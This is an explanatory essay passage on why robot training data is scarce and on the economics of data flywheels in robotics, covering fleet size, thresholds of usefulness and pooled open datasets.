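Training data are scarce. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) explains that robotics has no equivalent of the huge public stock of text that language models learned from. Each recorded demonstration occupies a robot and the person controlling it, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. According to Understanding AI, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, contains 3,500 hours. Yu and colleagues' 96 phone-packing robots worked about 660 robot-hours in a day, and at that rate they would pass that total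 in less than a week.

How much a company gains from having more data than its rivals depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data diminishes. Suppose the failure rate falls with the fourth root of the amount of data. If a maker has ten times as much data as its rival, the rival's failure rate would then be about 1.8 times as high, for example 9% instead of 5%. That difference matters a lot if someone has to fix every failure by hand, but it may not be enough to make a customer replace robots that already work.

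Variety matters too, as Korniak and colleagues' tests with different objects showed. Thousands of hours of packing phones would teach a robot little about folding clothes. A maker with robots in many roles may therefore gain more than a maker with the same number in one role, if its shared policy can learn from all of them without too much interference.

Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that the flywheel has a "chicken-and-egg problem". Robots have to do useful work to gather good data, but they probably need a lot of data to become useful. Suppose each successful attempt saves a worker one minute and each failure wastes three. The robot saves time only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time will be hard to sell, so it won't get the practice that might raise its success rate to 80%.

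Yu and colleagues' results suggest a second threshold, which is fleet size. Their smallest fleets ended with worse policies than they started with, so a company with only a few robots may not be able to start the cycle in which use improves the robots, even if customers are willing to use them.

Companies therefore need another source of data first. They can pay people to control robots, record people at work, or train in simulation. Pathak is optimistic about simulation, but most of the experts the newsletter's writer interviewed are not. If Pathak's objection is right, a company could still gain a lasting advantage, but it may be whichever company first finds an affordable way to train a useful robot, and having many robots would come later.

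Open datasets could help smaller companies catch up. If 20 makers with 50 robots each pooled their recordings, they would have as much data as one maker with 1,000 robots, and probably more variety. They would need compatible formats, which the new ISO working group on humanoid datasets and China's plans for common interfaces might help provide. But companies could still choose not to share, and the one with the most robots has the least to gain from joining. A maker that trained on the pool would still be liable for what its robots learned from other companies' recordings, so it would need to know where each recording came from.
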